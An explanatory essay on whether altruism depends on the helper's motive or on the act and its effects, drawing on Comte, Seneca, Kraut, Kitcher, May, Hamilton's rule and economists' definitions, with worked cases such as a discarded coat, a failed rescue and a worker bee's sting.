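# Does altruism require an altruistic motive, or only an act that helps others?

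## What the dispute is about

Altruism, in the most common sense of the word, means helping other people for their own sake, and its usual opposite is egoism or selfishness. Suppose a retired teacher spends every Tuesday evening teaching two adults to read, without pay. Her pupils learn to read and can now apply for jobs they could not apply for before. She enjoys the company and being good at something again, and she looks forward to Tuesday evening all week. People who accept the common definition still disagree about whether cases like this are altruism.

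A woman gives up her evenings to teach two people to read, and she enjoys it. Some people would say this isn't altruism, or not quite, because she gets so much out of it. Others think her enjoyment is irrelevant as long as she cares about her pupils. Someone else might not ask about her feelings, since she gave up her evenings and two people can now read. And some hold that all help, including hers, ultimately aims at the helper's own good, a view philosophers call psychological egoism.

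The dispute is partly about people's motives and partly about what the word "altruism" means, and the two are easy to confuse. The Encyclopedia.com article *Altruism* describes a typical muddle. One person claims that there is no true altruism, meaning that nobody's motives ever leave the self out entirely, since charity brings approval and pleasure. Another replies that there is plenty of it, because many people make sacrifices to do charitable work. The reply may well be true, but it doesn't refute the first claim, which is about why people act rather than what they do.

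### Where the word comes from

The French philosopher Auguste Comte coined *altruisme* in 1851, as the historian Thomas Dixon recounts in *Altruism*, and the word reached English a year later. Comte wanted an opposite for "egoism" and made one from the Italian *altrui*, "of others" or "to others". He used it for something inside people, a group of instincts. Steiner (2015), in *Comte, Altruism and the Critique of Political Economy*, describes Comte's scheme of ten instincts, which was based on phrenology, the now defunct theory that each mental faculty has its own place in the brain. Five of the instincts, including hunger and sex, served the individual. Two more, the drives for domination and approval, needed other people but were still egoistic. The three altruistic instincts were attachment, veneration and kindness, which he placed at the front of the brain. He thought hunger was the strongest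 and least moral of the ten, and kindness the weakest and most moral. He saw bringing egoism under the control of altruism as the great human problem, and he founded a secular "Religion of Humanity" to do it.

The critic George Henry Lewes brought the word "altruism" into English in an October 1852 review, according to the literary scholar Suzanne Keen in *'Altruism' Makes a Space for Empathy, 1852*. Its meaning stayed loose for decades. *The Invention of Altruism*, a review in Reviews in History of Dixon's book of that name, with a reply by Dixon, gives examples. Writers put the word in quotation marks, partly because its mixture of Latin and Greek offended them. The jurist James Fitzjames Stephen thought it could only mean acting from someone else's motives, which he considered absurd. As late as 1897, a member of Parliament arguing against votes for women called woman "an altruist", meaning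 that she worked through somebody else.

The most important change in the word's meaning for this dispute came from the philosopher Herbert Spencer, the best-known theorist of altruism in Victorian Britain. In two earlier books he had treated altruism mainly as a feeling. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he defined it as all action that normally "benefits others instead of benefiting self", whether or not the creature is conscious. He included a single-celled organism that breaks up into its own offspring. He expected readers to find this "strange, or even absurd", but argued that conscious sacrifice grew out of unconscious sacrifice by tiny steps and that both are a loss of bodily substance. A mother loses some of her body when she gives her child milk, and a parent who works for a child uses up tissue. Comte's word had covered both the feeling for others and the action that follows from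 it, and in Keen's account Spencer separated the two.

The older definition stayed in use alongside Spencer's. According to *Defining Altruism*, a master's thesis from the University of Edinburgh, the first English dictionary definition of the word, published in 1884, included "regard for others, as a principle of action", which is closer to Comte's meaning than to Spencer's. Christians also came to accept the word. The clergyman Frederic Farrar asked in 1871 whether it was a better word than "charity", but by 1895 he was praising "genuine Altruism", and around the same time the evangelist Henry Drummond treated it as another name for Christian love.

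Both senses are still in use. The philosopher Richard Kraut, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism*, treats the sense about motives as the normal one and mentions a broader sense that covers any behaviour that benefits others. A mother bear who risks her life for her cubs is altruistic in the broader sense, whatever goes on in her mind. The word can also mean the moral doctrine that the good of others ought to be one's main goal, but people can accept or reject that doctrine without settling whether the teacher or the bear is altruistic. Dixon also notes that campaigns for kindness and happiness now recommend doing good to others on the ground that it is good for one's own mental health. If the campaigns succeed, there will be many more helpers like the teacher.

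### Effects, costs and desires

Three facts about the teacher's evenings matter here: how the lessons affect her pupils, how they affect her, and why she gives them. Any one of these can change while the other two stay the same. Her pupils might learn nothing, even though she tries as hard and enjoys teaching as much. She might come to dread the lessons but keep giving them for the same reason, while her pupils do just as well. Or she might teach exactly the same lessons only because she needs a job reference.

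What a person wants is the hardest of the three to pin down, because people want some things only as a means to other things. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Doris, Stich and colleagues give the example of a woman who wants an espresso. She believes the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street, so she comes to want to go there. This is an **instrumental desire**, one she has only because she thinks satisfying it will lead to something else she wants. If a friend handed her an espresso at her front door, she would have no reason to go.

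Not every desire can depend on a further one, because the chain would then either run on for ever or go round in a circle. Some desires must therefore be **ultimate desires**, desires for something for its own sake. The wish for a headache to stop is an everyday example. Someone might also want it to stop so they can work, but most people would want it gone even if they had nothing else to do.

Ultimate desires can have almost any object. Some are for one's own pleasure or a friend's recovery, but others are neither self-interested nor altruistic, such as the desire to see an enemy suffer, to do one's duty, or to see great works of art survive. So if altruism requires an altruistic motive, showing that a helper was not acting out of self-interest does not show that she was altruistic. She might have been doing what she took to be her duty, with no particular concern for the person she helped.

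A **side effect** of an act is a result the agent did not act to obtain, whether or not she foresaw it. The woman who walks to Main Street wears down her shoes, and she may know it, but that is not why she walks. Pleasure can also be a side effect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* gives the example of a runner who comes second in a race. She is happy if she wanted to finish in the top three, and disappointed if she cared only about winning. Her happiness depends on her already wanting something other than happiness, in this case a top-three finish.

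The teacher's ultimate desire is unclear. She may ultimately want her pupils to learn to read, with her enjoyment as a side effect. Or she may ultimately want pleasant evenings, and want her pupils to do well only because lessons that go well are pleasant. In both cases she turns up on Tuesday, teaches well and goes home happy.

A person may also act from both desires at once. Kraut describes a driver with mixed motives, who slows down where children are playing because she cares about them and also because she wants to avoid prosecution for reckless driving. In Kraut's view, a single motive cannot be both altruistic and self-interested, but a single act can come from motives of both kinds.

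### Six cases

Real acts of help differ in all three respects at once, so it is hard to tell what a disagreement is about. This is easier to tell in simple cases where the facts are not in doubt.

A man puts out a bag of rubbish without realising that his winter coat is in it. Someone who is sleeping rough finds the coat and stays warm. The man has helped a stranger and lost a coat, but he only wanted to get rid of his rubbish.

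The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a woman named Pam saves Jim from a burning office building. Suppose instead that she fails. She runs in because she wants Jim to live, but the smoke drives her back with burns on her hands, and Jim dies. She has sacrificed a good deal without benefiting him.

Kraut gives the example of a man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket and calls the box office so that someone else can have the seat. He gives up nothing except the time it takes to make the call. Kraut calls this pure altruism, which in philosophy means help with no self-interested motive at all, and distinguishes it from self-sacrifice, in which the helper loses something.

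A teacher who volunteers on Tuesday evenings gives up her time, her pupils benefit, and she gets a great deal of pleasure in return.

A businessman pays for a new hospital wing so that the town will think well of him. He would not have given anything anonymously. The patients get the same treatment they would have got if he had cared about them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evolution of Altruism*, a honey bee's barbed sting stays in a mammal's skin, and losing it kills her. A bee that stings a bear raiding the hive therefore dies, but her nestmates keep their home. Biologists count this as altruism because they look only at its consequences for reproduction. Okasha, in the encyclopedia's *Biological Altruism*, notes that in everyday speech an altruistic act needs a conscious intention to help, and he presumes that insects are not capable of conscious thought.

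There are two main ways of sorting these cases. On the **motive account**, an act is altruistic if the agent does it out of concern for the good of others. On the **act account**, an act is altruistic if it benefits others, usually with some loss to the agent, whatever the motive.

| Case | Motive account | Act account |
|---|---|---|
| The coat | No: the man wanted to get rid of rubbish | Yes: a stranger gains and he loses a coat |
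| The failed rescue | Yes: Pam wanted Jim to live | No: Jim gains nothing |
| The theatre ticket | Yes | Only if the act need not cost anything |
| The volunteer | Yes, if concern for her pupils moves her | Yes, unless her pleasure cancels the cost |
| The donor | No: he wanted a good name | Yes, unless his good name cancels the cost |
| The worker bee | No, if she has no concern for anyone | Yes |

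The two accounts give opposite answers on the coat, the failed rescue and the bee. For the ticket, the volunteer and the donor, the act account's answer depends on how much weight one gives the words "usually at some cost". Some of its supporters require a real loss, some require only that the agent should not come out ahead, and some require only that the act helps someone else. The volunteer is also difficult for the motive account, because nobody can apply it to her without knowing what she wants.

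Scholars who write books about altruism disagree on the same points. *Defining Altruism* collects 30 definitions from English-language academic books published between 1939 and 2021, found by searching library catalogues for titles containing "altruism" or a related word. Twelve of the definitions required the agent to bear a cost or a risk, three required only that the agent not benefit, and nine had neither condition. Fourteen required that the other person actually benefit, which rules out a failed rescue, while for 12 an intended benefit was enough.

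Definitions that required a cost or a risk were more likely to require a real benefit, not just an intended one. Among those that took a position on the benefit, 10 of the 11 that required a cost or a risk also required the benefit to be real, while 8 of the 11 that did not require a cost or a risk required only the intention to help. These numbers are small and rest on one student's reading of each book. The search also excluded books about biological altruism, such as that of bees, which helps to explain why all 21 definitions that took a position on whether the act must be intentional said that it must.

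## The view that altruism depends on the motive

The man who threw out his coat kept a stranger warm, but hardly anyone would call him an altruist. Most people would sooner use the word for Pam, who burned her hands trying unsuccessfully to save Jim. On the motive account, this is because Pam was trying to help someone and the man wasn't.

Schefczyk and Peacock (2010), in *Altruism as a Thick Concept*, compare behavioural and psychological definitions of altruism and conclude that the psychological ones fit ordinary usage better. This counts in favour of the view that altruism depends on the motive, since a definition of an everyday word ought to match how people use it. Usage can't settle the matter alone, because a biologist may reasonably give the word a technical meaning. But there is also an argument about why motives should matter so much, which is far older than the word "altruism".

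### Help that nobody intended

The Roman Stoic philosopher Seneca wrote *On Benefits* (*Seneca's Essays Volume III*), a treatise on giving and receiving favours, in the first century AD. To work out when one person owes another gratitude, he had to decide what a benefit is. He concluded that it consists "not in what is done or given, but in the intention".

Seneca argues first from how people feel about gifts. They often feel more grateful to someone who gives a little gladly than to a rich man who hesitates, grumbles and then tells everybody about it. The rich man, Seneca writes, "made an offering, not to me, but to his pride". If a benefit were simply the thing given, a larger gift would always be a larger benefit. Aeschines, a poor pupil of Socrates, had nothing to give when the other pupils brought presents, so he offered himself, and Seneca thinks he outdid them all. A benefit can also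 outlast the good it did. If a man rescues his friend from pirates and a different enemy later captures the friend, the rescue was still a benefit.

These examples show at most that gratitude depends on intention. A hungry family might reasonably prefer the grumbler's money. Seneca's cases of accidental help are stronger. He says nobody feels indebted to the Nile for carrying ships, to a tree for its shade, or to a horse whose speed saved its rider from danger, because none of them wished to help. A man who unknowingly does someone a service didn't wish to help either, and Seneca sees no reason to thank him more than the river. This answers the coat example. The same reasoning applies to people who help while trying to do harm, such as a man who aims a blow at Seneca and hits Seneca's enemy, or a witness whose blatant lies make the court pity the accused.

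He then compares benefits with injuries. If a stranger treads on your foot in a crowd, it would be unfair to hate him for it, but he is excused only because he didn't know what he was doing. Seneca infers that the same ignorance must cancel credit as well as blame. This is probably his best argument, because most people already accept the part about blame. The match between credit and blame isn't perfect, since people also blame carelessness, which isn't intentional, but it holds for a pure accident like the coat.

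Intention also determines whom a benefit is for. Suppose someone saves a boy's life while hating the boy's father. The father is overjoyed, and in that sense gains as much as anyone. Seneca says that if gaining were enough, the boy's mother, grandfather, friends and whole country would also have received a benefit, with no obvious place to stop. He holds that the rescuer gave the benefit to the boy, whom he meant to help. In modern terms, the rescue was altruistic towards the boy, and the father's relief was a side effect.

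### Wanting another person's good for its own sake

But goodwill is a loose idea. A shopkeeper wishes his customers well, in a sense, because happy customers come back. Modern philosophers have made the motive account stricter. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Doris, Stich and colleagues describe a "standard account" on which an act is altruistic when it is motivated by an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being.

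Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, treats the steps from an ultimate desire to an action as a chain of causes, so one would classify an act by the desire that began the chain. The businessman who paid for the hospital wing may have wanted it built so that patients would recover there, and wanted them to recover so that they would speak well of him. Although he wanted the patients to get better, the chain would then begin with his desire for a good name, so his gift wouldn't be altruistic on the standard account.

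According to the same encyclopedia article, a 2013 review by Clavien and Chapuisat found that some economists and anthropologists use a weaker notion, which the two call "preference altruism". It requires a preference for improving other people's welfare at some cost to oneself, but the reason for the preference doesn't matter. The businessman could qualify, provided his gift counts as a cost. This notion may be all an economist needs to predict donations. But it is inadequate if "altruistic" is supposed to mean the opposite of "selfish", since the businessman cares about the patients only because he cares about his reputation.

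The standard account also covers small acts of help. In *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, May (2011) imagines a man called Omar who tells a stranger, Kima, that the floor ahead is slippery. Omar may simply want her not to fall, or he may want to avoid the guilt he would feel if she did, or to get the pleasant feeling of having helped. People tend to keep the word "altruism" for great sacrifices, but May credits Thomas Nagel (1970) with the point that the debate is about the motives behind all helping.

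Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, distinguishes the subject of a desire, the person who has it, from its object, what the desire is for. Every desire belongs to somebody, so if Omar wants only Kima's safety, the fact that this desire is his own doesn't show that he is trying to please himself. Moran points out that people want many things as ends in themselves, including fame, revenge and raw shellfish, and it seems arbitrary to say that another person's good could never be among them. Altruistic desires are therefore possible, though this doesn't show that anybody has one.

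On this view, an altruistic act must aim at the other person's good. Kraut, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a student of literature who thinks James Joyce's *Ulysses* is one of the greatest achievements of the human mind and wants there always to be readers who can appreciate it. If he teaches people to read it for the novel's sake rather than theirs, he isn't acting altruistically, even if it enriches their lives. The same would be true of the volunteer who teaches reading on Tuesdays if her real concern were the survival of books.

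The learner doesn't have to see the benefit. A child may think of tennis lessons only as fun, but Kraut would still call the instructor altruistic if she gives them because they are good for the child.

### Kitcher's conditions

The philosopher Philip Kitcher has tried to say more exactly what goes on in an altruist's mind. Kitcher (2010), in *Varieties of Altruism*, sets biological altruism, which concerns reproductive success, apart from psychological altruism, the kind that matters for ethics. His idea of the psychological kind is that other people change what the agent wants. He compares her wants with those she would have had if nobody else had been involved, and he sets four conditions:

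1. She wants something different from what she would have wanted in that case.
2. The change brings her wants closer to what she thinks the other person wants.
3. Her wants change because of what she thinks the other person wants.
4. They don't change because she expects to gain by it.

Suppose Anna comes home hungry and finds half a pie in the fridge. If she lived alone, she would eat all of it. But she shares the flat with Ben, who is working late, and she thinks he will want some. So she comes to want only half of it and leaves him the rest, expecting nothing in return. Anna meets all four conditions.

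Small changes to the story make her fail the conditions one at a time. If she is only hungry enough for half the pie anyway, Ben still gets his supper, but he has made no difference to what she wants. If she is angry with him and finishes the pie when she would otherwise have left some, he has made a difference, but in the wrong direction. If she finds Ben such difficult company that the thought of his coming home spoils her appetite, he gets what he would like, and she wants less pie because of him, but not because she thinks he would like some. If she leaves him half because she hopes to borrow his car on Saturday, she is responding to what she thinks he wants, and her wants have moved towards his, but only because she expects to gain.

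Kitcher's comparison allows for degrees of altruism, which is an advantage over the standard account, on which a desire is either ultimate or not. Anna might leave Ben a mouthful, half or everything, and the closer her wants move to his, the more altruistic she is. The comparison also gives a clear reason for not counting the man with the coat as an altruist, since he wanted the same things he would have wanted if no stranger had existed.

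The conditions refer to what the other person wants, however, while the standard account refers to what is good for them, and these can differ. If Ben has diabetes and badly wants the cake his mother sent, Anna might hide it for the sake of his health. Her concern for his well-being makes her altruistic on the standard account, but she has moved away from what he wants, so she is not altruistic if one takes the second condition literally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, the two definitions look less different in light of Kitcher's commentary.

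In another case, Anna has no particular concern for Ben but believes that flatmates have a duty to share food when the other one wants it. She thinks he wants some of the pie, so she leaves him half and expects nothing in return. She meets every condition as listed, but one could say that she left the pie for the sake of the rule.

### Moral motives that aren't altruistic

On the standard account, what Anna does out of duty isn't altruism, and Kraut gives two examples that support this. In the first, someone borrows a book, promises to return it within a week, and does so because he promised. His motive is moral, but he isn't trying to do the owner any good. If he gave her a book because he thought she would enjoy it, that would be altruistic. In the second, a mother thinks her adult son would benefit from her advice, but keeps quiet because it isn't her place to interfere. She is treating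 him with respect, but it would be odd to call her silence altruism, because she is holding back something she believes would be good for him.

The philosopher Thomas Schramme uses the word more broadly. He takes altruism to be the ability to adopt the moral point of view and the disposition to act on it, so the borrower and the mother are both altruists. Many moral philosophers of the last two centuries have likewise treated altruism and moral concern as the same thing. Doris, Stich and colleagues, who discuss Schramme's 2017 paper in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that the disagreement may be purely terminological.

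Helping someone out of duty is probably altruistic in a broad sense, but the narrow usage, which requires concern for the other person, is more helpful here. "Because I promised" and "because she would enjoy it" are different reasons, and a word that covers both can't mark the difference. A person can also be scrupulous about her duties and quite cold towards the people she owes them to.

The difference is harder to see when the duty is to help someone. Stich describes a woman named Emma who obeyed her community's moral norms as a child because she thought God would punish her if she didn't. As an adult she no longer expects punishment from anyone, but she still wants to obey some of the norms, now for their own sake. Suppose one of them is that people should take food to neighbours who are ill, and Emma brings a sick neighbour a casserole. She is an altruist if her ultimate desire is for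 her neighbour to eat properly, but if it is to obey the norm, she is like the man returning the book.

Emma's behaviour might show which motive she had if someone else had already helped. If she wanted her neighbour fed, she would be content to find that the family next door had brought more than enough food. If she wanted to do her duty, she would still have to bring her casserole.

Emma's upbringing doesn't by itself determine which desire she has. Stich thinks people probably often acquire ultimate desires from the norms around them, and that where those norms require helping, some of the desires will be for helping others. People who act on these desires are altruists by his definition. So moral training can produce altruism, even though a desire to do what one's training requires isn't altruistic. Some philosophers think a desire's origin affects whether it is fully altruistic, but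 on the standard account all that matters is what the person now wants and whether they want it for its own sake.

### Wanting to be the one who helps

Some desires concern both oneself and another person. Someone whose friend is suffering, for example, may want to be the one who ends the suffering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stich, Doris and Erica Roedder found such desires hard to classify as egoistic or altruistic, and concluded that both concepts are somewhat vague.

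In their 1998 book *Unto Others*, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson sorted desires by whom they are about. They called desires about oneself alone self-directed and desires about someone else alone other-directed. They put relational desires, which connect oneself with someone else, in a separate category that is neither egoistic nor altruistic.

May thinks this is a mistake and uses three cases to show it. Milhouse wants to kiss Lisa for its own sake and doesn't care how she feels about it. He kisses her without asking, which upsets her and delights him. His desire is about both of them, but it is plainly selfish. Nate sees a car flip over and trap a woman called Brenda, and he immediately wants to save her himself, although others nearby could do it. His desire is also about both of them, but he cares about Brenda's welfare. Liz wants a game of tennis that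 she and her friend Tracy will both enjoy, and she plays well enough to challenge him without embarrassing him.

May classifies ultimate desires by who has to benefit for the desire to be satisfied. He calls anyone who has to benefit an "essential beneficiary". Milhouse gets what he wants only if he enjoys the kiss, but Lisa doesn't have to enjoy it. Nate gets what he wants only if Brenda benefits. An ultimate desire is egoistic if the agent is the only essential beneficiary, and altruistic if someone else is one.

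For a motive to be altruistic, the agent must want the other person's benefit for its own sake, and not just need it to get something else. May imagines that Jimmy wants to enjoy kissing Beatie, but will enjoy it only if she does. He doesn't want her enjoyment for its own sake, so his desire is still egoistic.

In Liz's game, both players are essential beneficiaries. May classes her desire as altruistic, though perhaps not purely so. He is more confident that it isn't egoistic, because she wants Tracy's enjoyment for its own sake and not as a means to her own.

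May's test improves on sorting desires by who is mentioned in them. If everybody's ultimate desires were like Milhouse's, we would say that people are entirely selfish, but on Sober and Wilson's scheme egoism would be false, because his desire is relational. May's test also clearly classifies the desire to be the one who helps a friend as altruistic, because one can't satisfy it unless the friend is better off.

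I'm not sure this removes the vagueness, though.

Suppose another driver reaches Brenda first, and Nate pushes him aside to lift the car himself. Nate still can't get what he wants unless Brenda benefits, so his desire passes May's test. But concern for Brenda alone wouldn't explain the push. Part of what Nate wants is a role for himself, and the test doesn't measure how large that part is. This hardly matters in the original case, because nobody else was lifting the car.

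### Kind intentions that do harm

An altruistic act can still be a bad one. Kraut says that someone may mistakenly think she is making another person better off, and that person may even share the mistake. Something about her motive is then admirable, though she should not have done what she did.

Someone with an altruistic motive may also be right about the benefit and still do wrong. A doctor might tell a dying patient that he will recover because she wants his last weeks to be happy, and they may well be happier for it. Many people would think she had no right to deceive him, but she lied out of concern for his good, so on the motive account the lie is altruistic. The mother in Kraut's example is a milder case. If she had ignored her scruples and given her son the advice for his own good, she would have acted altruistically but, by her own standards, wrongly.

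The recipient's objections don't by themselves make an act wrong or unkind. Seneca's examples are surgery, cautery and confinement in chains, which people hate at the time but which may do them good. He says a coin is still good when a barbarian refuses it because he doesn't recognise the stamp. Gratitude doesn't prove that there was a benefit either. A man who hates his brother may thank whoever kills him, but if he was better off with his brother alive, the killer has injured him. Seneca requires an act to do the person good as well as being meant to, which is stricter than the motive account, on which the intention is enough.

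Schefczyk and Peacock object that a purely descriptive definition of altruism, whether in terms of behaviour or motives, leaves out its normative side. They argue that altruism is what philosophers call a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" and "brave" do. When we call somebody brave, we describe how she faced danger and also give her some credit for it. It does sound strange to call the doctor's lie altruistic and offer no praise. But just as a soldier can be brave in an unjust war, the doctor can deserve credit for caring about her patient and blame for lying to him.

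### A good motive without a deed

If altruism depends on the motive, a person might be altruistic without doing anything. Seneca emphasizes intention too, but he thinks a benefit requires both the wish to help and the deed. He says that a man who wished to lend him money but couldn't supply it is still his friend, and that he would like to do something for the man in return but doesn't owe him anything. Pam, who failed to reach Jim, therefore gave him no benefit in Seneca's sense.

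That doesn't settle whether she was altruistic, because Seneca is asking what people owe, and we are asking how to describe what they do. A story he repeats from Cleanthes, an earlier Stoic, is more relevant. Cleanthes sends two slaves to find Plato. One searches the whole colonnade and elsewhere, and comes home exhausted without him. The other sits down to watch a street performer and happens to see Plato walk past. Cleanthes praises the one who searched and has the other flogged. Calling someone altruistic is more like Cleanthes's praise than like a judgment about what they are owed. Pam is like the slave who searched, and the man with the coat is like the one who found Plato by chance.

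On the most plausible version of the motive account, concern for another person has to move the agent to do something, but the attempt need not succeed. A woman who can't get into the burning building and runs to call the fire brigade has done enough, even if they arrive too late. A bystander who wishes Jim well but stays on the pavement has done nothing that could be called altruistic. May raises a less obvious case, in which someone has both an altruistic motive and an egoistic one but acts only on the egoistic one. The businessman might feel sorry for the patients, for example, without this influencing his decision to pay for the wing. May suggests that this might not be altruism at all, and it is hard to see how it could be, since he didn't act on his pity.

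## The view that altruism depends on the act and its effects

Supporters of the act account point out that people who are ill or hungry need help whatever the helper's state of mind. The businessman's reasons for paying for the hospital wing, for example, made no difference to how well the patients recovered. If altruism matters mainly because help matters, it seems odd to call Pam an altruist when Jim died anyway, but not the man whose money built a hospital wing.

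Effects are also easier to establish than motives. Clavien and Chapuisat (2013), in *Altruism across disciplines*, suspect that the controversy over altruistic motives may never end, because it is so hard to show that no self-interested motive, perhaps an unconscious one, lay behind an act. If altruism requires an altruistic motive, nobody may ever be sure whether a particular gift was altruistic, but a researcher can usually find out what it cost and who received it. A disease isn't the same thing as its symptoms just because doctors find it hard to diagnose, and the same may be true of altruism and its effects, but someone who has to count cases still needs a criterion they can apply.

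For some questions the motive hardly matters. Economists and anthropologists have long argued about *homo economicus*, a model in which people care only about their own money and pleasure. In laboratory games, many people anonymously give money to strangers, although they know they will get neither money nor reputation in return. These gifts are evidence against the crudest version of the model, in which people care only about money, whether the givers felt pity or were following a rule. A version that includes the pleasure of giving is harder to refute.

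Defining altruism by its effects lets biologists compare creatures that have no intentions. Even slime moulds, which lack a nervous system, can be altruists in the biological sense.

### Biological altruism and Hamilton's rule

In biology, an organism behaves altruistically when it raises the reproductive success of others and lowers its own. Biologists measure both in **fitness**, roughly the number of offspring an organism leaves, and most count over its whole life. In some spiders and mantises, the female eats the male during or just after mating. If food is scarce and he has little chance of finding another mate, submitting may leave him with more offspring than escaping would. In that case, Clavien and Chapuisat point out, his apparent sacrifice isn't altruistic in the biological sense.

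Genuine cases of altruism are puzzling. Okasha, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes vervet monkeys that call out when they see a predator, which warns the others but draws attention to the caller. A monkey that kept quiet would benefit from the others' calls without taking the risk, so one would expect quiet monkeys to leave more offspring each generation until no callers remained.

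The biologist William Hamilton published the best-known solution in 1964. Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes an animal help its relatives may be helping copies of itself. Hamilton's rule states when such a gene can spread:

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the fitness the helper loses, *b* is the fitness the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, the probability that both carry copies of the same gene from a shared ancestor. In species like ours, *r* is ½ for full siblings and ⅛ for first cousins. If an animal has one fewer offspring because it helps, selection favors the help only if it gives a full sibling more than two extra offspring, or a first cousin more than eight. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had joked that he would jump into a river for two brothers or eight cousins.

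Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, tested Hamilton's rule on small birds they had studied in a valley in Sheffield since 1994. Most nests fail, mainly because of predators, and birds that lose a brood too late in the season to try again often help to feed another pair's chicks. Each helper raised a male chick's chance of surviving to join the breeding population by about 6.2 percentage points. An average brood has 8.9 fledglings, 53% of them male, so one helper adds 8.9 × 0.53 × 0.062, or about 0.29 surviving males. (The calculation leaves out females because most move away, and nobody can tell which survive.) The helpers' average relatedness to the brood was only 0.16, which makes *rb* about 0.047. Helpers also slightly improve the father's chance of living to breed again, but feeding another pair's chicks lowers a helper's own chance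 of survival. Hatchwell and colleagues found that the benefits outweighed this cost, so the birds satisfied the rule.

A substantial minority of the helpers fed chicks that weren't related to them. This didn't make them less altruistic, because whether an act is biologically altruistic depends only on the recipient's gain in fitness (*b*) and the actor's loss (*c*). Relatedness helps to explain how such behaviour can spread.

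The spread of altruism depends on whether altruists tend to help other altruists. Okasha illustrates this with a game in which organisms meet in pairs. Two altruists get 11 units of fitness each, and two selfish organisms get 5 each. When an altruist meets a selfish organism, the altruist gets nothing and the selfish one gets 20. Suppose that half the population is altruistic. If organisms pair up at random, altruists average 5.5 units and selfish organisms 12.5, so altruism declines. If like always meets like, altruists get 11 and selfish organisms 5, so altruism spreads. In this population, altruists do better than selfish organisms when more than about 77% of their partners are altruists.

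The reasoning applies even to things that have no desires and aren't alive. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, a study of evolving robots, found that the rule accurately predicted the outcome even though the robots' artificial genes violated several of its assumptions. Biologists still disagree about how much the rule explains. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the most general version covers every case of natural selection, including those in which *r* is zero. AlphaGalileo's *The science of sacrifice* (2025) reports on another general version by Matthijs van Veelen, who believes that it closes the debate and that the explanation of cooperation depends on the details of each case.

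### Altruism outside biology

A woman who gives half her savings to flood victims may still have as many children as she would have otherwise, so biologists have no reason to call her an altruist. Economists do have a reason, because they count costs and benefits of any kind, usually in money. Clavien and Chapuisat call this **behavioural altruism**, meaning behaviour that benefits others at some cost to the agent, who has no foreseeable way of being compensated.

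Schefczyk and Peacock explain that economists leave out the pleasure of giving when they count the cost of helping, so a donation still has a cost for a donor who enjoys giving. Economists also count what the agent could have had instead. If a decorator paints a charity's office for £100 on a day when she could have earned £300, she has made money, but her help has cost her £200.

Experimenters usually measure what a person has lost by the end of a game, while biologists measure losses over a lifetime, so they can disagree about whether an act is altruistic. A person who gives money away in a laboratory may be following a habit of generosity that helps her make friends and serves her well everywhere else.

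Behavioural altruism doesn't require kindness either. In some experiments, subjects pay to fine a player who has taken advantage of the group, although they can't gain by it. The fine makes him more cooperative towards other people later, so the punishment counts as altruistic. Clavien and Chapuisat think most punishers want revenge.

Clavien and Chapuisat's other category is **preference altruism**, which requires only a preference for helping others at some cost, whatever the reason for it. The businessman could qualify. They imagine someone who goes without luxuries and regularly gives the money to charity. She is a preference altruist even if she does it for the warm glow or to improve her chances of entering Paradise.

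Ramsey (2015), in *Can altruism be unified?*, discusses a still less demanding notion, **helping altruism**. Doris, Stich and colleagues explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it requires the recipient to benefit but doesn't require the helper to lose anything. They report Ramsey's view that some eminent primatologists and psychologists use the word "altruism" this way. In *Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees* (2006), for example, children of 18 months readily helped other people to achieve their goals, and three young chimpanzees did so less reliably. The experimenters didn't need to show that the children lost anything by helping, but they did conclude that such helping requires an altruistic motivation.

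### Favours that come back

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers introduced the phrase "reciprocal altruism" for help that benefits the helper because the recipient later returns it. Vampire bats die if they go without food for more than a couple of days, and a bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for a hungry companion. Okasha reports studies showing that bats were more likely to share with those that had recently shared with them. Trivers also discussed large reef fish that let small fish clean parasites from their mouths. If a predator attacks, the large fish sometimes waits for the cleaner to get out before fleeing, even though it could swallow the cleaner and flee at once. It may get hurt while it waits, but it can return to the same cleaner many times.

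Whether this is altruism depends on the definition. Suppose a farmer spends a week in July bringing in a neighbour's harvest and expects the neighbour to do the same for him in August. The farmer isn't a biological altruist if the arrangement leaves him better off over his lifetime, and the same is true of the bats. Okasha accepts that most models of reciprocal altruism are therefore misnamed, although lifetime fitness is hard to estimate. The farmer isn't a behavioural altruist either, because he can foresee the return. He wants his neighbour's harvest brought in, so he could be a preference altruist if one counts the week in July as a cost and ignores the help he expects in August. He is clearly a helping altruist.

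| Case | Biological | Behavioural | Preference | Helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker bee's sting | Yes | Yes | No, if she has no preferences | Yes |
| The coat in the rubbish | Not unless he has fewer children as a result | Yes | No | Yes |
| The charity donor who wants a warm glow | Not unless she has fewer children as a result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The theatre ticket | No | Only if the phone call is a cost | Only if the phone call is a cost | Yes |
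| The farmer's week in July | No, if it pays over his lifetime | No | Only if August doesn't cancel the cost | Yes |

### Accidental altruists

The man who threw out his coat is an altruist on two of these definitions, which is hard to accept. Schefczyk and Peacock discuss a similar case, in which someone leaves a cherished book on a bus and another passenger enjoys it. They use it to argue that an altruistic act must have the goal of benefiting someone else at the agent's expense.

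Even if economists give "altruism" a technical meaning that lets them ignore lost books, accidents can still mislead them. Schefczyk and Peacock cite an experiment by the economist James Andreoni, in which players could contribute to a common fund. He paid some of them according to their rank in the group instead of the amount they earned. Under that scheme, contributing no longer makes the group richer, so players who still contribute have probably misunderstood the game. In an ordinary experiment, such players would look generous. An economist who wants to show that people aren't selfish has to exclude them, which requires finding out something about what they were trying to do.

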